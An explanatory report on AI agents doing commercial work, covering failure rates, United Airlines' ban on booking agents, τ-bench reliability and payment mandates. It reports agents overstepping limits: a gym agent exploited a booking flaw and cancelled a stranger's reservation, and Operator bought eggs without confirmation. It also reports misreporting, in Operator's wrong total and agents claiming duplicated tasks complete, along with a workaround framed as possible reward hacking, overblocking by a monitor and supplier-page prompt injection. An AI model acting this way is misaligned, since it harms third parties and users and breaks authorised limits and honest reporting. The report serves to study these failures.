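# AI agents in travel, procurement, supply chains and trading, and how they fail

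## Handing a commercial task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. Companies and individuals now give agents routine commercial work, such as booking trips, buying supplies, bargaining with suppliers, restocking warehouses and trading. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. The agent's mandate is what the principal has authorised it to do, within any limits the principal has set. Any action outside the mandate is an unauthorised action, even if it helps to reach the goal.

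People in the field define "agent" differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who defines an agent as software that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### One order of printer paper

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to keep at least ten boxes of printer paper in the storeroom, buy only from approved suppliers and spend no more than $200 per order. This instruction contains both the goal and the mandate. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes the model the instruction and a list of the tools it may use. The model first requests the stock record, and the harness fetches it and adds the answer, six boxes, to the model's input. Because six is fewer than ten,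 the model then chooses an action, a price search at the approved suppliers.

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short line in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details, and the harness executes it. The result, four boxes for $168 with delivery on Thursday, comes back as more text. The loop then repeats with the result added to the earlier text. The model issues another tool call to place the order, and a confirmation number comes back. The next step is to log the purchase and stop. If the cheapest offer had been $230, the model should have asked the manager before ordering.

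The model works only from that growing text, and its context window limits how much of the text it can take into account at once. On a long job the harness has to cut or summarise older material, and the $200 cap may be lost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler loss, in which a summary turns "not checked" into "verified". It also notes that agents can fail to use evidence that is still in the text.

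An AI agent receives its manager's instructions and the output of its tools in the same stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent follows instructions in outside text that it should treat only as information. For example, a supplier's product page might contain a line telling purchasing agents to choose the premium pallet. A human buyer would take the line for an advertisement or a joke, but an agent might obey it. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, the danger is greater when an agent browses the open web, where it meets more outside text, and when it has the tools it needs to act on that text, such as one that sends money.

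When an order times out without a confirmation, the agent can't tell from that alone whether the supplier received it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs in simulated services with faults of this sort built in. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where the confirmation was missing but the records could show whether the action had gone through. When the first request was still on its way, it did not yet appear in the records, and the models' second attempts created duplicates in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. Li caused these faults on purpose, so the percentages don't measure how often real orders go wrong. Much of the remedy lies outside the model. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request could carry a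 unique reference number and the receiving system ignored repeats.

The same model can handle an error correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to pay several coworkers $200 each, and the first payment went through but returned an error. On one attempt the agent checked, found the money had arrived and moved on, but on another it paid the same person again, and the task's scoring did not detect the extra $200.

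Offices automated reordering long before language models. A conventional rule might order four boxes of a particular paper from supplier A whenever stock drops below ten boxes. If the supplier discontinues that paper, the rule fails and someone gets an error message. The rule does only what a programmer wrote down, so a programmer could have foreseen most of its failures. An agent can search for a replacement, which is usually what the manager would want, but it can also choose the wrong paper size or a supplier that has a good price but isn't on the approved list.

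In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue that a user who delegates a task with a vague instruction also gives the agent discretion over how to do it. From 163,487 Reddit posts, largely from programming communities, they identified 23 ways agents depart from what users expected, including overstepping their authority and claiming work they had not done. When they asked 73 experienced users about these failures, the ones users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

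### What agents do today

The best public data on AI agents still comes mostly from software engineering. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from companies and developers who build on its models. Software engineering made up nearly half, and no other field, including finance and e-commerce, accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so 73% is an upper bound.

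Stein's study counted tools instead of calls. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and financial transactions were a fast-growing, high-stakes area. Downloads don't measure purchases, though, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring live use by surveying 86 deployed systems, though these included pilots. In 68% of them, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The survey data are from 2025, and agents have been given larger jobs since. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which analyses the use of OpenAI's agent Codex, finds that a rising share of users delegate tasks that would take an experienced person more than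 a day.

The evidence on commerce itself is thinner, and it conflicts. The payments trade publication PYMNTS described agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), and agents that cut supply-chain decisions from days to minutes in *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026). But its survey of 60 technology executives at large US firms, reported in *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), found that every wholesaler and 90% of retailers limited agents to looking things up. Only 5% of retailers let an agent execute anything, and then only with human approval. If the 60 executives are split evenly among wholesale, retail and construction, that 5% is one company. The survey is small, but it covers what firms permit, so it is a better guide to ordinary practice than accounts of the most advanced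 users.

Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, has built an AI assistant into its service. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) uses data on 31 million Ctrip users. People used the assistant mainly to explore, well before they placed an order. Questions about attractions made up 42% of requests.

| Sector | Routine task | Where a person still decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
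| Travel | Finding and comparing options; in some products, booking the hotel | The traveller usually places the order | Live use at Ctrip (*Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*) |
| Procurement | Comparing offers, bargaining with suppliers | Firms are still working out how much authority to give | Reports of live use, without counts (PYMNTS) |
| Supply chains | Looking up stock, speeding up routine decisions | Staff carry out the action at nearly all large wholesalers and retailers | Small survey, plus reports of faster adopters (PYMNTS) |
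| Trading | Executing trades, some through brokers that give agents access | Little sign of a person directing each trade | Cryptocurrency trades in tool-call data, some perhaps simulated (Anthropic) |

*Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 213 procurement executives said AI of all kinds was delivering less value in purchasing costs than in other areas.

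The approval column may also overstate human oversight. Most people seem to want a person to make the final decision. The 289 US adults in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) were willing to let AI do much of a task while they retained oversight, approval or the final decision. But a manager who approves 300 orders in a morning is not reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that where approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy states. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still monitoring it. But code is easy to test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of supervision may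 develop more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Trust in agents can also fall. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of surveyed firms that let agents change live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a steep drop in one month may be partly due to changes in who answered the survey. The figure also combines firms that already do this with firms that only plan to, as adoption statistics often do.

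### What the errors cost

A principal can make a rough estimate of what it stands to lose, its failure exposure, from four numbers:

E = N × p × L × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of actions in a period, p the share that go wrong, L the loss from each error and r the share of that loss the principal recovers through refunds, returns or corrections. Suppose a company's agent places 10,000 orders a month. If 0.5% go wrong at $200 each, the company loses $10,000 on 50 bad orders. It recovers 80% of that, so the remaining loss, E, is $2,000 a month. Checking each order for one minute would take about 167 hours of staff time a month, and many companies would rather bear the loss.

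If the errors are independent, the net loss is also fairly steady from month to month. In roughly 19 months out of 20, there will be between 36 and 64 bad orders and a net loss of between about $1,400 and $2,600.

Now suppose the individual orders are fine, but each month there is a 0.5% chance that one shared fault spoils all 10,000. For example, the supplier might start listing prices per pallet while the agent keeps reading them as prices per box. The expected monthly loss is still 0.005 × 10,000 × $200 × 0.2 = $2,000, but the company now loses $400,000 in one month out of 200, on average, and nothing in the rest. This is correlated failure, in which many actions or agents go wrong together from a single cause.

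The company could run the agent for years without losses and wrongly conclude that it was safe, because the fault has only about a 6% chance of appearing in any given year. The recovery rate would probably also fall in a large failure, since a supplier who takes back 50 mistaken orders may well refuse 10,000. With no recovery, the loss is $2 million. Stein describes the same problem on a larger scale, where many agents run on the same few models and a bad update to one model could affect every company that depends on it. Stein also says that the wider structural risks from agents are mostly theoretical so far.

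### Errors over many steps

The p in the formula is the chance that a whole order goes wrong, and an order can take many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and nothing gets corrected, then a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. Wang and colleagues calculate that the chance is below one half by 69 steps. To complete 50 steps 95% of the time, an agent would need about 99.9% reliability per step. A ten-step task at 99% per step succeeds about 90% of the time, so the ten-step habit that Pan and colleagues found looks sensible.

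The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that the task would take a human, so every agent has a half-life. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as the work proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, success rates for tasks of different lengths, are not enough to determine whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, the failure rate can appear to fall in pooled data even when it is constant or rising within each task. Zhao also ran four experiments with two openly available models and found that asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account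 for the largest part of the effect.

Most importantly, the simple sum leaves out correction. An agent that looks up its order after a timeout, or rereads the mandate before paying, can repair a mistake before it causes a loss. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model that uses made-up rates. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no correction, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of fixing an existing error, about 60% do.

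Real agents often miss that chance. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, because the agent built on it. In the example of buying paper, an agent that misreads the stock as zero boxes will then compare bulk prices, pick a bulk supplier and arrange a larger delivery, and each of those steps is reasonable given the one before. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake while there was still time to correct it. The agents ignored it in 88% of those cases.

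In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway because of this feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but, without such feedback, stayed stuck. None of these runs involved buying anything, but purchasing looks closer to the computer-operating case. An ordering system will reject a product code that doesn't exist, but it will return the usual confirmation number if an agent orders forty boxes instead of four.

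## Booking travel and the United Airlines ban

Booking a trip is harder for an agent than ordering printer paper because it has to get the dates, airport, fare class and traveller's name right, and airlines often don't allow changes to their cheapest tickets. The seller may also object to dealing with an agent. In November 2026 United Airlines prohibited passengers from using AI agents to book its flights, regardless of how well the agents do it.

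### What agents can book

Hotels are the easier case. Google began completing US hotel bookings inside AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, on August 27, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The traveller describes the trip, compares a list of hotels and picks one. If the hotel chain or booking site is one of Google's ten partners, which include Marriott, Hilton, Booking.com and Expedia, a "Continue on Google" option appears. The traveller then chooses a room type, sees the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay.

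This is a narrow mandate, since the traveller picks the hotel and sees the terms before paying. The hotel or booking site remains the merchant of record, meaning the seller for payment purposes, and handles customer service, so a traveller who ends up with the wrong room knows whom to call. According to PhocusWire, Google passes on only the data relevant to the booking and nothing from the earlier conversation. That protects the traveller's privacy, but it also means the hotel can't notice that a guest who asked for two beds has booked a room with one.

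Google's AI Mode can show fares from more than 300 airlines and travel sites and email travellers when a price changes, but they still can't buy the ticket through Google's checkout. Google announced plans for hotel and flight booking in November 2025. Nine months later, its product manager James Byers told PhocusWire that the company was still thinking about flights. PPC Land attributes the difficulty to fraud controls, complicated fares and the economics of selling airline tickets, rather than to any weakness in the models.

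Other agents don't depend on such partnerships. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots among the agents that consumers use for research and purchases. To book a flight, an agent like this needs the customer's personal and payment details, and it may have to use a website the airline designed for people.

In the first part of a test, the consultancy Bain & Company gave three large language models 60 requests for flights in the main markets of three large European airlines, without naming any airline. The models went directly to an airline's website only about 5% of the time. They often sent the user to an online travel agency even when one of the three airlines was their first choice for the trip.

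Bain then tried to book trips with several major European and North American airlines and two large online agencies. It used plug-ins for the agencies, browser agents that click through a site as a person would, and airline links that a model generated from the request. Bain counted an attempt as a success if the tool reached the payment page. None of the tools did so reliably, although attempts through the agencies went better. Browser agents regularly stalled on date pickers and fare selectors, looping for 10 to 20 minutes before sending the user to an agency or a price-comparison site. CAPTCHAs, two-factor logins and session time-outs stopped other attempts.

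Bain counted an attempt as a success if the agent reached the payment page, which is a lenient test because an agent could get there with the wrong date selected. But many of the obstacles were security checks meant to keep software out, so a better model might not get past them, and might not be welcome if it did. Bain advised airlines to make their offers easier for machines to read because the agencies were already ahead, but United did the opposite.

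### What United prohibited, and why

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced that it would keep unauthorised third-party AI agents out of its website and app, and restrict their access through travel agencies and aggregators (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). On the same day it changed its contract of carriage, the terms a passenger accepts by buying a ticket. The new terms prohibit "The use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket", or to buy any other product or service (Schlappig, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, 2026). *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (Slashdot, 2026) also lists check-in and account changes. United reserved the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the rule (Cross, *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, 2026).

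United's definition of an AI agent includes assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act autonomously or semi-autonomously, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Human approval is the usual safeguard for an agent's purchases, but a traveller who has a browser assistant fill in the booking form would seem to break the contract even if they check every field before approving the purchase.

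The definition also includes software that only searches for flights. Schlappig warns that the wording could cover tools that frequent flyers use to find seats they can book with miles. But the prohibition itself concerns buying, changing and servicing, so a search tool may count as an AI agent under the contract without doing anything the contract forbids agents to do.

One reason United gives for the change is that sharing a login with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information. The risk is real, since an agent with a password may be able to reach everything in the account, and an attacker can use prompt injection to misdirect it. A week earlier, Bank of America had warned customers never to give agents their user IDs and passwords, according to Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification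 company Trua, told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens instead. Trua has an obvious interest in that solution, but a credential that only lets an agent book one flight would be safer than a shared password.

United also warns of unintended purchases, account changes and use of miles. Agents sometimes act without their users' permission, as in the Melbourne gym booking described in the next section. This concern would support requiring passengers to confirm each purchase, but United's ban applies even when they do.

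The third reason is that federal aviation and transport rules require a person to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. An agent can't verify what is in a suitcase, so it makes sense to keep it away from that step, but this does little to justify stopping it from buying the ticket months earlier.

A commercial motive would explain the breadth of the ban better. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the company wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Airlines have some reason to fear this, since the models in Bain's first test mostly bypassed airline websites and steered users towards agencies. PPC Land makes a similar point about Google's hotel partners, which lose the chance to offer upgrades and loyalty membership on their own payment pages. The security concerns may still be valid,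 but United's announcement restricts only "unauthorized" agents, so the company could later admit some on its own terms.

### A ticket that the airline can cancel

So far, an unauthorised action has meant one outside the principal's mandate. In the United case, the traveller may have authorised every step and the agent may have bought the right ticket, but United hasn't agreed to let an agent buy it. United's *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025) already bound passengers to its terms when they bought a ticket. If the current version works the same way, an agent's purchase both commits the traveller to the contract and breaches it.

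Suppose an agent pays $300 in March for a flight in June, and United cancels the reservation two days before departure, when the cheapest replacement costs $700. The traveller is $400 worse off if United refunds the fare and $700 worse off if it doesn't. A prepaid hotel could add to the loss. The loss will usually be larger the longer United waits to cancel, because late fares tend to be higher and the traveller will have made more plans around the flight.

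In the formula for failure exposure, p is now the chance that United detects the agent and cancels the ticket, and making the agent more accurate does not reduce it. The chance may be small for one traveller. Smalley reports that banks and airlines are finding it increasingly hard to tell customers from their AI assistants. If so, United could also cancel the ticket of someone who booked without an agent.

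The risk is greater for a company that books staff travel through an agent. If it holds 200 United tickets that the agent bought in the same recognisable way, United could identify the pattern and cancel them all at once, which would be a correlated failure even though every booking was correct. Until the rule is clearer, it is safer for the agent to compare flights and a person to buy the ticket. United says it will publish guidance on the restrictions, including where to get help when an agent does something unintended, so it seems to expect that some customers will keep using agents.

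### The freedom to delegate

People have long asked spouses, secretaries and travel agents to book their flights. Someone with poor eyesight, or with 15 connections to compare, may have good reason to use software instead, and would argue that the choice of helper is theirs. US courts and legislators have begun to consider this argument, mostly outside travel.

The leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In March 2026, a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that injunction on August 4. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates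 Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The judges were also concerned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

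Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Perplexity's agent can keep shopping on Amazon for now. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, and the underlying lawsuit was still continuing in August (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

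The decision probably won't help United passengers much. Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar this kind of traffic, but United is relying on a contract. Amazon also had to ask a court to stop Perplexity, whereas United can cancel a ticket itself and leave the passenger to complain afterwards. The court's reasoning may even help United, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, it is natural to conclude that the user also breaks its terms.

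A proposed law could change this. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, argues that people and businesses need a real choice of agents to keep a few large companies from dominating the market. The bill would require the platforms it covers to give authorised third-party agents access on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents would use a separate interface instead of the user's browser, which might also ease the worry about shared passwords. But the firm points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, which would matter to someone with a disputed ticket.

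### How reliably agents handle airline tasks

Airlines can use their own agents to serve customers, whether or not they allow customers' agents. Researchers have tested that job in more detail than booking on the open web. The best-known test is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024 at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In this job the agent acts for the airline, which may be held liable for the agent's mistakes, as Air Canada was in Moffatt v. Air Canada after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a fare.

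The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. The agent gets a written policy, a database of flights and reservations, and tools to look up and change bookings. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see, for example to ask for a different flight and accept a certain extra cost. The agent has to find the reservation, check the request against the policy, get the customer's consent and make the change. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that changed the wrong flight fails the task even if it was polite to the customer.

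Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. For this they defined pass^k, the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

An agent with an apparent 90% success rate would therefore succeed eight times in a row less than half the time. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code, where a programmer can test several versions and keep the one that works, but a traveller can't buy eight tickets and keep only the correct one.

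To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 54%.

The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard. An agent could average 90% by always solving 45 of the 50 tasks and never solving the other five, and its pass^8 would be 90%. Real results fall in between. On Sierra's leaderboard, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 46% of the airline tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^4 of 22.5%. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, its pass^4 would have been about 4.5%, so the model must have been far more reliable on some tasks than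 on others. Zhao found that pooled data on long tasks can mislead in the same way.

Intermittent failures are much harder for an airline to plan for than consistent ones. If its agent always fails at, say, bookings with three passengers and a voucher, testing will reveal the problem and the airline can send those customers to staff.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2024. Sierra's successor benchmark, τ²-bench (Barres and colleagues, 2025), kept the airline and retail tasks and added a telecoms section. There the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk them through steps such as changing a phone's settings. The figures below, published by Yao and colleagues and by Anthropic, are for single attempts.

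| Model | Date | Test | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | June 2024 | τ-bench | 35.2% | 61.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | τ²-bench | 70.0% | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | τ²-bench | – | 88.9% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | τ²-bench | – | 91.9% | 99.3% |

Developers have released stronger models since February, so these scores are a floor for what agents can do now. Even so, a score of 91.9% on one attempt guarantees a pass^8 of only about 51%, though the true figure is likely higher because tasks vary in difficulty. Anthropic also helped Sonnet 4.5's airline score by adding instructions to the airline's policy that addressed the model's known weaknesses.

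### The upgraded fare

Anthropic's launch results for Opus 4.5 left out the airline tasks, but its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), describes what the model did in one of them. A distressed customer needed to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy did not allow such changes, and the answer key required the agent to refuse.

The policy did allow any passenger, including one in basic economy, to move to a higher cabin by paying the difference. Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket to standard economy, so that the ban on changes would no longer apply, and then changing the flights. The scoring program marked this as a failure because the reservation was supposed to stay as it was.

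Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and there is a good case for that view. The written policy permitted each step, the customer would pay the airline for the better fare, and many people would praise a human clerk who thought of it. The agent also didn't tamper with the database or mislead anyone.

The case against the workaround is that it defeats the purpose of basic economy, which is cheap because the buyer gives up the right to change the ticket. If travellers can get that right back later by paying for an upgrade, they can all buy the cheapest fare and upgrade only when their plans change. The airline then loses money from the people who would have paid for flexibility in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that in other settings a clever way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a rule or goal in a way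 its designers did not intend.

The agent did only what the written policy allowed, so the airline's complaint would be with whoever wrote the rules. But a clerk who noticed the gap might use it for a few sympathetic customers a year, while an agent that reliably finds it could offer the workaround to every basic economy passenger who asks for a change. A high pass^k would then make the gap more expensive for the airline.

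## Bookings and purchases the user did not authorise

The airline agent that proposed the upgrade stayed within the written policy, but in two well-documented cases an agent did something its user had not authorised. One cancelled a stranger's gym reservation in Melbourne, and the other spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs.

### The cancelled gym reservation

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an AI agent to get him a place in a gym class that often filled up. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran through OpenClaw, an open-source harness that let him instruct it over WhatsApp. Bird had already used the software to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report.

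The agent used a flaw in the gym's booking system to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had, as a test, cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, and that Bird was now third.

Bird told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but the agent could not. The other person would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and nobody seems to have told them, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Bird then had the agent email the booking software's developer about the flaw, after approving the message himself. He learned of the cancellation only because the agent reported it. The incident cost him no money, so his failure exposure would not include it.

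The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked his question, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it did so afterwards. The order matters because the security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had invited the result by asking for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. That argument fails if the agent had already acted. Even if Bird asked first, the agent could have answered no, because he had asked whether it could move him up.

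Most of the evidence for the story comes from Bird's account and his messages with the agent. He has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that many people doubted the story because of his job.

A later experiment makes his account more plausible. The security firm Aikido built an imitation gym and ran the same model in an April version of OpenClaw. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another (fictional) member's reservation in two, although nobody told it to exploit a flaw. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, since two cancellations in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Aikido also ran the model without extended reasoning, and its researchers thought the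 model would have refused more often with it. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top labs usually refuse to do such things.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, giving it access to the credit cards he had saved there.

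Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to the delivery service Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19 and paid another $18.24 for a tip and delivery, service, priority and bag fees.

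OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. Instead, it reported this order only afterwards and gave the wrong total, $19.68. Fowler first learned of the purchase and its correct total from a card alert. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The eggs were delivered, and Fowler paid for them.

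OpenAI's next agent, ChatGPT Agent, was sometimes too restrictive. When a reviewer at Understanding AI asked it to replace a smart light bulb, its security monitor blocked a web page on the grounds that the user had never asked to buy a bulb.

### What a spending limit would stop

Fowler's order involved two failures that can also occur separately. Operator treated a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, and it skipped the required confirmation. Had it asked for confirmation, Fowler could have refused the purchase despite the misreading. Skipping that step would have been a failure even if he had wanted the eggs, because Operator would have bought them at a price he had never seen.

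In the gym case, the agent seems to have understood what Bird wanted but harmed someone else to get it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cited the case as an example of specification gaming, which means much the same as reward hacking.

| Failure | Example | Would a spending limit stop it? | A more direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
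| Misreading the request | Buying eggs instead of finding them | Only if the purchase exceeds the limit | The agent restates the task before it starts |
| Skipping a required approval | Ordering without confirmation | Only if the purchase exceeds the limit | The payment system refuses to pay without approval |
| Harming a third party | Cancelling a stranger's reservation | No, because the cancellation was free | The booking system blocks the action |

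A $30 limit would have blocked Fowler's $31.43 order but allowed an unwanted $25 order. The limit caps the loss from each error but doesn't make errors less frequent.

Asking for approval can also fail if the user sees only the agent's summary, because the summary may be wrong. If Operator had asked Fowler to confirm, it might have asked him to approve $19.68. That same week, it told him an internet plan was $13 a month when the page offered $13 off his current price. Fowler caught that error by looking at the browser window.

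Users can also put the limits in the prompt. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow, a journalist at TechRadar, now tells every agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. These instructions would have covered the gym case, but they work only if the model follows them. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people.

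### Authorised but unwanted

An agent can also buy something its user doesn't want while staying within its mandate. It might reorder coffee for someone who has stopped drinking it, or book a flight that fits the traveller's calendar but leaves at five in the morning.

A customer who objects to a card payment can ask their bank to reverse it through a chargeback. The merchant loses the money unless it can show that the charge was valid. In ChannelX's *I didn’t buy that, my AI did*, Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants with these disputes, divides chargebacks into fraud, merchant error and buyer's remorse, and argues that agents create a fourth kind. If an agent buys coffee the customer didn't want, the purchase isn't fraud, because the customer gave the agent the card and the task. The merchant made no error, because it sent what the agent ordered. It isn't quite buyer's remorse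 either, because the customer never chose the coffee.

According to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa and Mastercard publish no dispute code specific to agents, so the code depends on how the customer describes the problem. If an agent acts on a vague instruction, the customer could complain that they never authorised the order or that the product was wrong. The two complaints get different codes and require different evidence from the merchant, even when the purchase is the same. To answer a complaint that the order was unauthorised, the merchant has to show what the customer allowed the agent to do, and often only the agent's developer has that record.

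Chargeflow also sells dispute services, so both companies profit when merchants worry about chargebacks. Readers can check their claims about dispute codes against the networks' lists, but their warnings of a coming wave of disputes are harder to assess. Chargeflow describes four patterns in agent disputes without saying how common any of them is. ChannelX supports the warning with a finding that 85% of UK shoppers would trust an AI system to order and pay, but the survey counted only people who already planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. Chargeflow cites a Visa survey of 2,065 US adults, which found that 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

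A conference panel in June 2026 identified the same gap independently of the vendors (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya said that companies were negotiating liability one by one, with no standard for purchases the user didn't intend. Another panellist, Matt Maher, expected customers to complain to the shop whatever its terms. He said he would ask Gap for a refund if his agent bought the wrong blazer there.

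### How a signed payment mandate works

A signed payment mandate is a record of what a user allowed an agent to buy, signed with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the user's permission into two records. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and with which card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either mandate can be open, which sets limits without specifying a purchase, or closed, which covers one exact purchase.

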